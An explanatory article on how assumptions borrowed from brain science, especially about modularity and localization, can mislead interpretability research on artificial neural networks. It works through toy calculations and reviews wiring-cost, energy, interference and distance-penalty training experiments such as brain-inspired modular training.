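# When assumptions from brain science mislead the study of artificial neural networks

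## Brains, artificial networks and the assumptions carried between them

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs through many small, connected calculations. It learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. Its builders can read every number inside it but often cannot explain how it reaches its answers. Researchers in the field of mechanistic interpretability try to work out what computation those numbers carry out. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) gave an early statement of the field's central claim, that researchers can find meaningful algorithms in a network's weights by studying the connections between artificial neurons.

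Neuroscience has worked on a similar problem for far longer, and interpretability researchers borrow from it openly. *Trading places*, an article on the neuroscience news site The Transmitter, describes interpretability as a sort of connectomics (the mapping of a nervous system's wiring) for artificial systems, and reports that neuroscientists have brought their tools and explanatory frameworks to the field. A review, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), likens the field's rise to psychology's move from behaviourism, which treated the mind as a black box, to cognitive neuroscience. Ideas also move from artificial networks to neuroscience. Lindsay's *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (2022) proposes using artificial networks to check whether neuroscience's analysis tools work, and calls the similarity between biological and artificial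 networks "rough". Whether an assumption carries over from one to the other depends largely on where they differ.

### Units, weights and training

The smallest part of an artificial network is the unit, or artificial neuron. A unit multiplies each number it receives by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function to produce its activation. Bau Lab's *Neuron Interpretation*, a teaching page, gives an example in which three units pass on the activations 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6. A unit that receives them with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 adds 0.068, −0.008 and 0.606 and outputs about 0.67. Another unit, with weights −3.33, −4.50 and −0.92, gets a sum of about −3.02 and outputs 0, because the function in this example, ReLU, replaces every negative number with zero. Units form layers, and each layer receives the activations of the layer before it.

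Training sets the weights. It usually starts from random values, runs examples through the network and computes the loss, a number that grows as the outputs get worse. Calculus gives the slope of the loss L with respect to every weight w, and gradient descent moves each weight a small step downhill:

w ← w − η · ∂L/∂w

If the slope is 2 and the step size η is 0.01, the weight falls by 0.02. Training repeats this for all weights over many examples. The procedure doesn't use a unit's position. Long connections take extra material and energy in a brain, but an artificial network has no penalty for them unless researchers add one to the loss.

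The transformer, the design behind today's large language models, splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. One common tokenizer cuts "unhappiness" into "un", "h" and "appiness" (Keller and Eisenmann, 2026, *Understanding Large Language Models*). Each token gets a long list of numbers, which the layers revise in two ways. Attention heads carry information from one token's list to another's, so that an earlier "baseball" can push "bat" towards its sporting sense. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), made of ordinary units like those above, process each token's list separately. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) describe the list as a running sum, called the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds its result to. They also point out that rotating the stream, together with all the matrices that read from it and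 write to it, would not change the model's behaviour. A researcher who asks what the 512th number in the stream stands for may therefore be asking about an arbitrary choice of coordinates.

### Features, circuits and interventions

The assumption that each unit stands for one thing is sometimes right, but it mostly fails in language models. In *Interpretability vs Neuroscience*, Chris Olah (2021) mentions a unit in the image classifier InceptionV1 that he and his collaborators all know as a car detector. Keller and Eisenmann recount a 2023 attempt to have GPT-4 explain the units of the smaller GPT-2. The explanations matched the behaviour of more than 1,000 units well but failed for the vast majority, partly because many units respond to several unrelated concepts.

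Researchers look for features, which are directions or patterns in a network's activations that they treat as representing something. For example, a feature might be a pattern across hundreds of units that grows stronger when the text is about Texas. To find features, researchers often use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to rewrite the first one's activations as a few active features out of many. It might turn 4,000 activation values into 30 active features from a list of 50,000, including the one for Texas.

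A circuit is a small part of a network that still carries out a particular task when researchers disable or replace the rest. Keller and Eisenmann describe a candidate circuit in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic. They say that when asked for the capital of the state that contains Dallas, the model first identifies the state as Texas and then its capital as Austin.

Ablation is a common intervention in which researchers disable or replace a unit's activation to see what the network can no longer do. It is the counterpart of a lesion in a brain. Researchers can also ablate features. Olah cites work by Hilton and colleagues, who ablated features of a game-playing network and left it unable to detect one particular enemy, while its other skills stayed intact.

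Attribution patching estimates how much the output would change if a unit took its value from a contrasting input. Suppose a unit has activation 1 on a prompt about Dallas and 3 on the same prompt about Oakland, and the slope of the score for "Austin" with respect to that unit is −0.5. Swapping in the Oakland value would then change the score by an estimated (3 − 1) × (−0.5) = −1. Measuring the actual change requires a separate run of the network for each unit, whereas one gradient calculation gives estimates for all of them. The estimate is linear, so it can be poor when the response is curved and the swap is large.

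### Three senses of modularity

Structural modularity means that connections are dense or strong within groups of units and sparse or weak between them. Functional modularity means that different tasks depend on different sets of units, wherever those units are. Anatomical modularity, the strictest kind, also requires the units that serve one function to be strongly interconnected and close together, either in physical space or in a space that researchers have assigned. Textbook pictures of the brain, with one patch of cortex for faces and another for language, can lead readers to assume that all three occur together.

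Four units are enough to break the package up. Let a network receive two positive numbers, x and y, and give two outputs, their sum and the size of their difference. Its middle layer holds these units:

- unit 1 outputs x
- unit 2 outputs x − y, or 0 if that is negative
- unit 3 outputs y
- unit 4 outputs y − x, or 0 if that is negative

Units 1 and 3 add up to the sum, and units 2 and 4 add up to the difference. For x = 5 and y = 3, the activations are 5, 2, 3 and 0, and the outputs are 8 and 2. Ablating either pair reduces its output to 0 and leaves the other output unchanged. This is complete functional modularity, yet the units in each pair are neither connected to each other nor adjacent in the list. Reordering the list, and moving each unit's weights along with it, would not change any output, so adjacency plays no part in what the network computes.

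Clear structure can also come with almost no division of labour. Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks from two halves of 100 units each, densely connected inside, and varied the fraction p of possible connections that ran between the halves. Each half received its own handwritten digit. The network had to report one of the digits if both were odd or both even, and the other digit if not. The halves needed to exchange only a single bit, odd or even, so each was free to specialize in its own digit. A common measure of structural modularity, Q, compares the connections inside groups with what chance would put there. In this design it equals

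Q = ½ · (1 − p)/(1 + p)

which runs from 0, when every unit connects to every other, to almost ½, when hardly anything crosses between the halves.

There is no agreed measure of functional specialization, so Béna and Goodman used three. They retrained a narrow readout to see how well each half could name either digit. They searched for the 5% of weights most useful for naming a digit and noted which half held them. They also measured how similar each half's activity stayed when only one of the two digits changed. All three measures rose with Q, but mostly at high values. The readout and activity measures began to rise only above Q = 0.49, where fewer than about 100 of the 10,000 possible connections between the halves remain in each direction. The weight measure began to rise earlier, but only slightly until about Q = 0.4. At Q = 0.35, which they count as a high degree of structural modularity,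 the halves showed little or no specialization. One toy task cannot establish the threshold for other networks, but it does show that a division of labour cannot be inferred from a wiring diagram. Béna and Goodman draw that lesson for brains as well as for machines.

### What differs between the two systems

| | Brain | Artificial network |
|---|---|---|
| Position in space | Every neuron has a physical place, and long connections take up room | A unit has a number in a list; distances exist only if researchers assign them |
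| Energy use | Signals and wiring draw on the animal's energy supply | The hardware draws power, but the loss normally contains no charge for it |
| Access to internal states | Partial and noisy; a scan typically averages over hundreds of thousands of neurons | Complete; every activation and every weight |
| Repeatability of experiments | No two brains share the same neurons, and access to any one neuron ends | Anyone with a copy can test the same unit again |
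| Learning rule | Unsettled | Gradient descent on a loss that researchers chose |

Brains and artificial networks may still have similar learning rules. In *Direct Fit to Nature*, Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein (2020) ask whether brains also learn by brute-force fitting to vast numbers of observations.

Olah's essay compares experiments on artificial networks with experiments on brains. Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic who says he knows little neuroscience, lists six reasons why his job is easier than a neuroscientist's. He can record every unit's response to millions of images, without noise, and return to the same unit the next day. He knows the strength and sign of each connection, whereas even a complete connectome would show only which neurons connect. Image networks reuse the same weights across the whole image, so early vision in InceptionV1 has about 1,000 distinct units, compared with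 about 150 million neurons in V1, the first visual area of the human cortex.

Researchers studying an artificial network can also synthesize a stimulus, using an algorithm that starts from random noise and adjusts the image until it strongly activates a chosen unit. Features appear in the image because they raised the activation, which helps researchers distinguish a detector of dog heads from a detector of ears or fur. Olah cautions that the technique depends on how researchers constrain the image. The other advantages of studying artificial networks are that researchers can ablate, force or rewrite any part of one, and that colleagues everywhere can study the identical network.

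Language models far exceed the figure of 1,000 units. Their residual streams can have tens of thousands of dimensions, and a single MLP layer typically has four times as many units as the stream has dimensions, according to Elhage and colleagues. Nobody studies those units one at a time. Full access to a model also does not guarantee understanding. The same team had every weight of its models but still reported much less success with MLP layers than with attention heads. With so many numbers, researchers need some prior idea of where to look and what to call the things they find, and the brain is the nearest source of such ideas.

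### Four borrowed assumptions

It is not a foolish source. In *Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* (2021), Olah writes that he used to think the link with neuroscience superficial. He changed his mind because his own investigations kept turning up things that neuroscientists had already found. In the same note he advises keeping a careful eye on the differences. Four expectations have made the crossing most often:

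- Modules and localization: each function depends on its own part of the network, which a researcher can find much as a neurologist finds a language area.
- A visual-cortex hierarchy: a network that recognizes images works upwards from edges through shapes to objects, in stages like those of the visual cortex.
- Psychological categories: words such as "memory", "fear" or "deception" name parts or features inside the network.
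- Biological limits on learning: what brains cannot learn, or learn only slowly, artificial networks cannot learn either.

Whether such an assumption succeeds depends on the goal. Kar, Kornblith and Fedorenko (2022), in *Interpretability of artificial neural network models in artificial Intelligence vs. neuroscience*, note that AI researchers call a network interpretable when they understand how its components contribute to its output, while neuroscientists want the components to correspond to brain areas or to phenomena such as top-down feedback. A network can meet the first standard without meeting the second. Someone who wants to know how an artificial network works doesn't need it to resemble the brain, and a comparison with the brain helps them only if it describes the network accurately.

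An assumption from neuroscience misleads researchers when it influences what they look for or conclude about an artificial network but does not hold for that network. A parallel that researchers notice only after finishing an analysis cannot have misled that analysis. A loose analogy that leads them to a real mechanism is not misleading either.

In the four-unit network, a researcher who expects units with a common job to sit side by side might ablate units 1 and 2 together as a "region". With inputs 5 and 3, the sum would drop from 8 to 3 and the difference from 2 to 0. Because both outputs are wrong, the researcher would wrongly conclude that the network mixes its two functions, although it separates them completely.

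## Why brains have modules, and which reasons apply to artificial networks

Neurons in one patch of cortex tend to do related work. A researcher who ablates two neighbouring units in an artificial network as a "region" assumes the same is true there. Neuroscientists have proposed several reasons why brains are organised this way, and each depends on a pressure that acts on brains. Each reason supports expecting modules in an artificial network only if training puts the same pressure on that network. The four reasons most relevant here are short wiring, low energy use, easier evolution when goals change, and less interference between tasks.

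### Short wiring

Around 1900 the Spanish anatomist Santiago Ramón y Cajal proposed that the shapes and positions of neurons economize on space, time and material. Later researchers expressed the idea as a quantity to minimize, the wiring cost:

C = Σ |wᵢⱼ| · dᵢⱼ

Here wᵢⱼ is the strength of the connection between units i and j, and dᵢⱼ is the distance between them. Suppose four units stand on a line, each at distance 1 from the next, and the only connections are A to B and C to D, each with weight 1. In the order A, B, C, D, each connection has length 1, so the total is 2. In the order A, C, B, D, the network performs the same computation, but each connection has length 2 and the total is 4.

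There are two ways to reduce long-distance wiring. Moving connected units closer together, while keeping their connections, turns existing structural modularity into anatomical modularity. Weakening long connections, while keeping the units in place, can create new structural modularity. Neither guarantees that the resulting groups do different jobs, as Béna and Goodman found with half-separated networks.

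Researchers have tested the first way most thoroughly on *C. elegans*, a worm about a millimetre long whose wiring diagram is nearly complete. In *Wiring optimization can relate neuronal structure and function*, Chen, Hall and Chklovskii (2006) kept the connections of 279 neurons fixed and calculated the layout that would need the least wiring. Most neurons' calculated positions were close to their actual ones.

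The same year, Kaiser and Hilgetag (2006), in *Nonoptimal Component Placement, but Short Processing Paths, due to Long-Distance Projections*, reached a less favourable result. They used a search algorithm to swap the positions of 277 worm neurons, and separately of 95 macaque cortical areas, without altering any connection. It found layouts with 48% less wiring for the worm and 32% less for the macaque. Cortical areas differ greatly in size, so some of those swaps would be physically awkward. When Kaiser and Hilgetag allowed swaps only between areas within 5% of each other in size, the algorithm still cut the wiring by 12.5%.

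The two worm results are compatible, partly because they use different cost functions. According to *Total Wiring Length Minimization of C. elegans Neural Network*, Chen, Hall and Chklovskii used positions along the body and got their best match with a cost that grew with the square of distance. Kaiser and Hilgetag used two-dimensional positions and unsquared length.

The remaining waste comes from long connections. More than 10% of the macaque connections span over 40 mm, in a cortex where no two areas are more than 69 mm apart. Kaiser and Hilgetag kept the positions but rewired the networks to connect mainly neighbours. This cut total wiring by up to 90%, but signals needed more steps to get from one place to another. They conclude that brains have some extra wiring because it reduces the number of processing steps. The evidence for pressure to reduce steps is weaker than the evidence for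 pressure to save wiring, because networks with randomly drawn connections also had nearly the shortest possible paths.

Even in brains, short wiring is only part of the reason for modules. Pérez-Escudero and de Polavieja (2007), in *Optimally wired subnetwork determines neuroanatomy of Caenorhabditis elegans*, note that wiring economy alone had failed to explain why the worm's neurons group into ganglia. Rubinov, Ypma and colleagues likewise write, in *Wiring cost and topological participation of the mouse brain connectome*, that conserving wiring explains many but not all aspects of brain networks.

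### Why position means nothing in an ordinary network

An ordinary artificial network has no dᵢⱼ to put into the formula. The four-unit network that computed a sum and a difference gave the same outputs in any order, and a short calculation extends this to every ordinary layer. Write one layer and the next as

h = f(Wx), y = Vh

where x is the input, W and V are tables of weights, and f is a function such as ReLU that acts on each unit separately. Let P be a matrix that reorders the units of h, and Pᵀ the matrix that restores the original order. Reordering the units along with their incoming and outgoing weights gives

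y = VPᵀ f(PWx) = VPᵀP f(Wx) = V f(Wx)

Reordering the units in a layer, along with their connections, does not change the network's output for any input, so the loss stays the same. A layer of 100 units has about 9 × 10¹⁵⁷ possible orderings.

Training doesn't favor any particular ordering of the units in a layer. Reordering the units reorders the gradients in the same way, so two networks that start out identical except for the order of their units, and see the same examples, still differ only in that order after every step. Initial weights usually come from the same random distribution for every unit in a layer, so every final ordering is equally likely. Gradient descent therefore has no tendency to place related units next to each other in the layer.

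This argument applies within a layer. Depth still matters, because later layers receive what earlier ones compute. The designer may also build in groups, such as attention heads, or an image grid in which each unit has a location. The argument rules out only anatomical modularity. Reordering the units doesn't change their connections, so a network could still have structural or functional modules whose units are scattered through the list.

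Those modules would need a cause other than short wiring. Even the penalty that researchers often add to discourage large weights, such as Σ |wᵢⱼ|, is 2 for both orderings of A, B, C and D. To make the penalty depend on wiring length, Sheeran, Ham and colleagues had to assign each of 100 units a place in an imaginary 5 by 5 by 4 box and multiply each weight in the penalty by the distance it spanned (*Spatial embedding promotes a specific form of modularity with low entropy*, 2024). Such experiments do produce more modular networks, but the pressure toward modularity comes from the distance penalty that the researchers added.

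### Modules from local interactions

The spatial arrangement of neurons can also produce modules without reducing wiring. Khona, Chandra and Fiete (2025), in *Global modules robustly emerge from local interactions and smooth gradients*, modelled grid cells, neurons in the entorhinal cortex that fire at regularly spaced locations as an animal moves. Grid cells form modules in which all cells share one spacing. The spacing jumps from one module to the next, although many measured properties of the tissue change smoothly along the axis on which the modules are arranged.

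In the model, neurons on a sheet influence only nearby neurons. If the width of that influence changes gradually along the sheet, the spacing also changes gradually and no modules form. Khona and colleagues then added a second local influence that was slightly wider and had a constant width across the sheet. The sheet split into a few modules, each far larger than the reach of either influence.

They call the mechanism peak selection. The fixed influence favours a set of separate spacings, like the notches on a ruler. The graded influence favours one broad range of spacings, which slides along the ruler from one end of the sheet to the other. At each point the sheet adopts the notch that the two influences together favour most. As the broad range slides, the winner stays the same for a while and then jumps to the next notch. The favoured spacings are approximately

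λₘ = d / (m + φ/2π)

where d is the width of the fixed influence, m is a whole number and φ depends on the shape of that influence. For φ = 0, the ratios between successive spacings are 3/2, 4/3, 5/4 and so on. In one animal the measured spacings were 98.4, 65.0, 48.4 and 38.8 cm, which give ratios of 1.51, 1.34 and 1.25. The match is very close, though it involves only three ratios and the researchers chose φ to fit them.

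The number of modules doesn't depend on the size of the sheet, and the boundaries between modules don't require a matching boundary in the underlying tissue. In MIT News' *How nature organizes itself, from brain cells to ecosystems*, Khona says there may be no gene or cell property that changes abruptly where the grid scale does. This makes a sharp functional boundary weaker evidence of a separately specified part.

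Peak selection requires distances between units, influences that fade with distance, and a gradient along an axis. A standard transformer layer has none of these. Convolutional image networks have local connections, but they reuse the same weights at every location, so there's no gradient across the image. Peak selection can produce sharp modules from smooth variation, but it gives no reason to expect them in networks that don't meet these conditions.

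### Saving energy

The human brain uses roughly 20% of the body's energy, and neurons use more energy when they fire. A brain can save energy with a sparse code, in which most neurons are silent at any given moment. One way to get a sparse code is to give each kind of task its own neurons, because the neurons for other tasks can then stay silent.

Short wiring and low activity can reinforce each other. Liang, Wang and Zhou (2020), in *Less is More*, simulated 50,000 spiking neurons in 100 separate squares. They began with random connections, then gradually replaced links between squares with links within them. Total wiring length, firing rates and the energy used to send spikes all fell, by orders of magnitude according to the paper. Dense local connections made neurons fire in bursts, which inhibitory neurons then shut down, leaving silent periods. The simulation shows that modular wiring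 can save energy, but it can't show that saving energy creates a division of labour, because the researchers did the rewiring themselves and the network had no task.

*Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2025) links energy to specialization more precisely. It derives when energy-efficient networks whose activations can't be negative give each variable its own neurons. The deciding condition is the range of combinations in the data, not statistical independence.

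A small calculation illustrates the point. Let x and y each vary between −1 and 1, with an average of 0 and no correlation, and let the energy be the average sum of squared activations. Separate units must carry x + 1 and y + 1 to stay non-negative. Mixed units could carry (x + y)/√2 and (x − y)/√2, each plus an offset. The variation contributes the same energy to both codes, so the comparison depends on the squared offsets:

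- If every combination of x and y occurs, separate units need offsets of 1 and mixed units need offsets of √2. The squared offsets add up to 2 and 4, so separate units are cheaper.
- If x and y are never both large, so that |x| + |y| is at most 1, mixed units need offsets of only 1/√2. Their squares add up to 1, against 2 for separate units, and mixing is cheaper.

If activity weren't penalized, the offsets would add no penalty and this reason to prefer either code would disappear. Language models normally have no penalty on activity. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026) point out in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* that nothing in a transformer's loss penalizes the number of active units. The hardware normally performs the same multiplications whether an activation is 0 or 5. Common penalties on large weights may limit activations indirectly, but they don't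 reward a unit for being inactive.

Researchers can add other biological pressures in the same way. Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, obtained modular connections from a training penalty modelled on the randomness of neural spikes. This result, like those from energy penalties, applies to networks trained with the penalty.

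### Easier evolution when goals change

A mutation that improves one function may damage others that depend on the same parts. Suppose such a mutation affects four other functions and has an independent 50% chance of harming each. It will leave all four unharmed in only 1 case out of 16. If the functions have separate parts, the improvement can spread by natural selection without those losses.

Modularity matters most when only part of the environment changes at a time. For example, an animal may face a new food while its predators stay the same. A lineage with separate parts for feeding and escape can adjust one without changing the other, so it may adapt faster than a lineage that uses the same parts for both. Khona and colleagues list faster adaptation among the likely reasons why modules are so common in nature. They also call modular solutions a vanishingly small subset of all possible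 solutions to a problem, which leaves open how evolution finds them. Simulations of evolution under changing goals have produced modular networks, but the results depend on how the goals change.

Ordinary training differs from evolution in two ways. First, it has one objective, the average loss over a fixed mixture of examples. The batches vary from step to step, but they are samples from that mixture, not new goals. Second, gradient descent can adjust millions of weights together, including changes that compensate for one another, without relying on chance mutations.

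Selection for adaptability has partial counterparts in artificial networks. Developers keep the designs that work well, so they might favour models that are easy to adapt to new tasks. Some training methods explicitly reward fast adaptation. However, a standard training run adjusts the weights to lower the current loss, so a network gets no advantage from being easier to retrain later.

### Interference between tasks

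Artificial networks also have the fourth problem. In 1989 Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that include a one, such as 1 + 4, until it answered all of them correctly. They then trained it on sums that include a two, and it soon lost the ability to answer the first set. This loss is called catastrophic interference or catastrophic forgetting. Robert French's 1999 review traced it to overlap between the units that store different things.

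It can happen in a single step of gradient descent. Consider two hidden units that feed one output:

1. The network has learned task A. An example of A gives the hidden units activations of 1 and 1. Both output weights are 1, so the output is 2, which is correct.
2. Training switches to task B, whose example gives activations of 1 and 0. The output is 1, but the correct answer is 0.
3. Gradient descent changes only the weight from the first unit, because the second was inactive. With half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 1, that weight falls from 1 to 0. Task B is now correct.
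4. The example from task A now gives an output of 1 instead of 2. No example of A was in the training data for this step, so nothing in the loss counted against the change.

For the weights that lead to the output, the general rule is

Δy_A = −η · e_B · (h_A · h_B)

Here η is the step size, e_B is the error on task B (output minus target), and h_A · h_B is the two tasks' activations multiplied unit by unit and summed. In the example, the formula gives −1 × 1 × 1 = −1. If no unit is active in both tasks, h_A · h_B is 0 and a step on B doesn't change A's output, which is the argument for functional modularity. The formula contains no distances, so each task's units could be anywhere in the layer and still provide this protection.

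Two tasks don't always need separate units to avoid overlap. If their activations on two units are (1, 1) and (1, −1), the dot product is 0, although both tasks use both units. ReLU outputs can't be negative, so for them zero overlap does require separate sets of active units. The residual stream and many other parts of a transformer can hold negative values, so tasks there can share units without overlap by using orthogonal directions. A researcher who looks only for separate units could miss this.

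Overlap can also help. If tasks A and B both need a larger output weight, a training step on B also improves A. Two tasks that require the same intermediate calculation may therefore do better with shared units, because separating them would mean learning it twice. The formula is a reason to separate tasks when they need conflicting changes.

The order of training affects how strong that pressure is. McCloskey and Cohen's network was trained on one set of sums and then the other, whereas language-model training mixes many kinds of text throughout. In the example with two hidden units, alternating between A and B with a step size of 0.5 leads to output weights of 0 and 2, which give the correct output for both tasks. Mixed training can thus resolve many conflicts that would cause forgetting if the tasks were trained one after the other. Forgetting becomes a more serious problem when developers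 train a finished model on a narrow set of new examples.

Han and colleagues describe a second kind of interference that occurs during processing. Predicting the next word near the end of a detective novel may require a model to handle grammar, deduction, a suspect's motives and the path of a bullet at the same time. If the codes for these overlap too much, they can degrade one another even when the weights aren't changing. Han and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of interference may be enough to explain the modular organization they report in language models. Their finding is consistent with this explanation but doesn't establish it, because they didn't vary the amount of interference.

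Experiments on smaller networks suggest that the conditions are narrower. In *When and why modular representations emerge*, Johnston and Fusi (2026) found that specialized groups of units emerged for complex behaviour, such as tasks whose rules depend on context, only when the input was low-dimensional (varied in few independent ways). These groups emerged without anatomical constraints. Johnston and Fusi also describe a form of specialization in which the modules are separate directions of activity rather than separate units.

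### Communication costs in hardware

Artificial networks arguably have wiring constraints too, because they run on chips, where moving data takes time and energy. Chip designers face a layout problem much like the brain's. *Placement and routing optimization in the brain* (Chen and Chklovskii, 2006) applied chip-design tools to the worm's neurons and found a layout that agreed reasonably well with their actual positions.

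In a mixture-of-experts model, a layer contains many separate MLPs, called experts, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. This reduces the computation per token, but the experts may sit on different chips. The tokens' activations then have to travel between chips, so engineers have good reason to keep that traffic low.

Traffic between chips takes time and electricity, but the loss normally doesn't include either. Swapping two experts between chips, and updating the addresses to which the router sends tokens, leaves every output unchanged apart from possible rounding differences, so the reordering argument applies to whole experts as well as single units. Gradient descent on such a loss doesn't favor putting two related experts on the same chip.

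Hardware does influence modularity through designers, who choose to divide a layer into experts and so build in structural modularity before training starts. This division doesn't determine what each expert does. Some designs also limit how many machines each token can be sent to, or add a penalty when a few experts receive most of the tokens. The limit makes the placement of experts matter during training, so the wiring argument partly applies. The penalty spreads tokens across experts but doesn't require related functions to be placed together.

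### What each reason predicts

Of the four pressures, only interference arises in standard training. The other three apply when someone adds their conditions through a penalty or a special design, and each should then produce a different kind of organization.

| Reason | What training must include | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Short wiring | A position for every unit and a charge on distance | Units with strong connections sit close together, and long connections are rare |
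| Saving energy | A charge on activity | Few units are active at once; variables get their own units when their values combine freely |
| Easier evolution | Goals that change one part at a time, with selection among variants | One function can change while the others keep working |
| Less interference | Tasks that need conflicting changes to the same weights | Conflicting tasks use different units or directions, while tasks with common steps share them |

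In an ordinary language model, then, the units that matter for arithmetic should be no closer together in a layer's list than randomly chosen units from that layer. Ablating them could still damage arithmetic and spare grammar. The boundaries between a model's modules may not match those of human psychology, because interference favors sharing units between any two tasks that need the same calculation, even if those tasks depend on different brain regions.

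## Experiments that train networks with a cost on distance

An ordinary loss does not reward a network for keeping related units together, but researchers can add a penalty on the length of its connections. They train one network with the penalty and another without it on the same task. If the rest of the training is the same, a consistent difference in modularity comes from the penalty.

### Forerunners

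Jacobs and Jordan (1992), in *Computational Consequences of a Bias toward Short Connections*, approached the question through brain development. Different regions of the adult brain do different jobs, but evidence from newborns had cast doubt on whether they do so at birth. If some modules form only as the brain develops, a learning process must be able to produce them. Jacobs and Jordan had already worked on artificial systems that discover modular structure in their environment, and in this paper they studied a preference for short connections.

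In *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005), Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon tested a different pressure, changing goals. They evolved small logic circuits and neural networks through random mutation and selection. Under a fixed goal, the successful networks were usually not modular, but modular networks evolved when the goal kept switching between tasks that shared the same subproblems. For example, a circuit had to compute whether X and Y differ and whether Z and W differ, then combine the answers with AND under one goal and OR under the other. A circuit with a separate part for each comparison only has to change its last step after a switch.

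In *The evolutionary origins of modularity* (2013), Jeff Clune, Jean-Baptiste Mouret and Hod Lipson showed that modularity can evolve without changing goals. Their small networks had to recognize patterns on the left and right halves of an artificial retina. Networks selected for both performance and low connection cost became more modular and adapted faster to new tasks than networks selected for performance alone.

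### Brain-inspired modular training

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, brought the connection cost to gradient descent. Their method, brain-inspired modular training (BIMT), has three steps:

1. Place the units. Each layer becomes a row of evenly spaced units, and the rows lie one above another. The length d of a connection is the sideways distance between its two units plus the gap between the rows.
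2. Charge for length. The loss becomes L = L_task + λ Σ d·|w|, plus a similar charge on each unit's bias, the constant that it adds to its weighted sum. The number λ sets how much the wiring matters compared with the task. If the rows had no width, every connection would have the same length, and the charge would be the ordinary penalty on large weights known as L1 regularization.
3. Swap units. Every 200 training steps, the program takes the units with the largest total weights in each layer. It checks whether each of them could shorten the wiring by trading places with another unit in its layer, and makes the best trade.

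Training includes swaps because gradient descent can't move a unit. Suppose a unit sits at sideways position 0 and has two connections of weight 1, one to an input and one to an output, both at position 2. With a gap of 0.5 between rows, the distance penalty is 2 × (2 + 0.5) = 5. Swapping the unit with an idle one at position 2 reduces the penalty to 2 × 0.5 = 1 without changing any output. Gradient descent would have to remove the original unit's connections and build a copy of it at position 2, and the loss could get worse in the process.

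Liu and colleagues first tried the method on formulas whose structure they knew. One network was trained to compute x₂² + sin(πx₄) and (x₁ + x₃)³, which have no inputs in common, and it split into two unconnected parts. Another was trained to compute x₁², x₁² + x₂² and x₁² + x₂² + x₃², and one of its middle layers ended up with only three active units, one for each square. A third network computed the square root of (x₁ − x₂)² + (x₃ − x₄)². It passed everything through a single active unit that closely tracked the quantity under the root. In each case a person could see the structure in a drawing of the weights, without ablations or other tests.

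The drawings also showed that a network trained to add two numbers and report the remainder after division by 59 had grown three parallel branches. To test what the branches did, Liu and colleagues ablated them one at a time, and accuracy fell from 100% to between 15% and 34%. These large drops suggest that each branch holds information that the others lack. That fits poorly with the paper's comparison of the branches to voters in a majority vote, since the result of such a vote would normally survive the loss of one voter.

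Another network learned to combine the 24 ways of reordering four objects. It used nine active embedding units, the same as the number of entries in the 3 × 3 matrices that mathematicians use to represent these reorderings. Although this count agreed with the theory, Liu and colleagues found that the units did not simply store linear mixtures of the matrix entries. The best linear match left a relative error of 0.56, where 0 would be a perfect fit.

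The layout of a BIMT network also depends partly on chance. When Liu and colleagues added noise with a standard deviation of one millionth to the initial weights of the addition network, the later layers ended up with quite different wiring. Other random initial weights produced different trees, usually with an odd number of branches. Someone who studied only one trained network could easily mistake such a detail for a requirement of the task.

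The method had little effect on accuracy in these tests. Accuracy stayed at 100% on three classification tasks. Errors on the formulas rose to about 1.3, 8 and 11 times their original size, but even the largest remained small.

### A test on circuit discovery

Liu and colleagues hoped BIMT would complement other interpretability tools. *Evaluating Brain-Inspired Modular Training in Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Nainani, 2024) tested BIMT with a program that searches for circuits automatically. Nainani trained five networks to classify handwritten digits: one with no penalty, one with plain L1, one with L1 and the distance penalty, one with L1 and the swaps, and one with full BIMT.

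Nainani searched for units that detect circles and units that detect straight lines. For circles, the program ran the network on an image of a 3, copied in one activation at a time from a run on an 8, and measured how far the output moved towards the output for the 8. It kept the units with the greatest effect as the circuit. Nainani then compared each circuit's output scores with those of the whole network, where a smaller gap means a more faithful circuit.

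| Training | Score gap, circles | Score gap, lines | Search time, circles | Search time, lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 8.94 | 7.12 | 95.4 s | 86.5 s |
| Plain L1 | 2.34 | 1.38 | 94.3 s | 86.1 s |
| BIMT | 1.27 | 1.33 | 93.8 s | 84.5 s |

Nainani concludes that BIMT significantly improves both the quality and the efficiency of circuit discovery. But it is hard to attribute the improvement to the distance penalty, because plain L1, which ignores distance, already achieved 86% of the reduction in the gap for circles and 99% for lines. With BIMT, the search was only about 2% faster than on the network without a penalty, while training took much longer and the swaps raised memory use by about half. Nainani's uncertainty ranges come from resampling the images, so they don't cover the variation between training runs that Liu and colleagues had found.

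Nainani also points out that if a network is made so sparse that few units remain active, each may have to serve several unrelated purposes. A drawing of the network would then be simpler, but the individual units would be harder to interpret.

### Functional and anatomical modules in recurrent networks

In a recurrent network, units also feed back into one another from one time step to the next, so connections can run between any two places on a sheet. Liu, Khona and colleagues (2023) used this design in *Growing Brains* to separate functional from anatomical modularity. They placed 400 units on a 20 by 20 grid and trained the network on 20 small tasks modelled on experiments with rodents and monkeys. The tasks share component computations, so groups of units that several tasks can use are helpful.

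Liu and colleagues first sorted units into functional groups by how much their activity varied in each task, without regard to position. They then measured the share of units with no group member among their eight neighbours, and the spatial spread of each group. To find out how much grouping would appear by chance, they shuffled the positions of the important units 10,000 times and recalculated both measures.

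Units in the same functional group were much closer together than in the shuffled versions when the network was trained with BIMT, but no closer when it was trained with plain L1 or no penalty. The groups don't depend on the distance penalty, since earlier recurrent networks had developed them on the same tasks without one. The penalty and the swaps brought the units of each group closer together.

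BIMT seems to have added this spatial organization with little loss of accuracy or sparsity. In the main experiment, it gave a better trade-off between the two than plain L1. With the units in a single line, and on a larger set of 84 tasks, the two methods had similar trade-offs, so the safer conclusion is that BIMT matched plain L1 rather than beat it.

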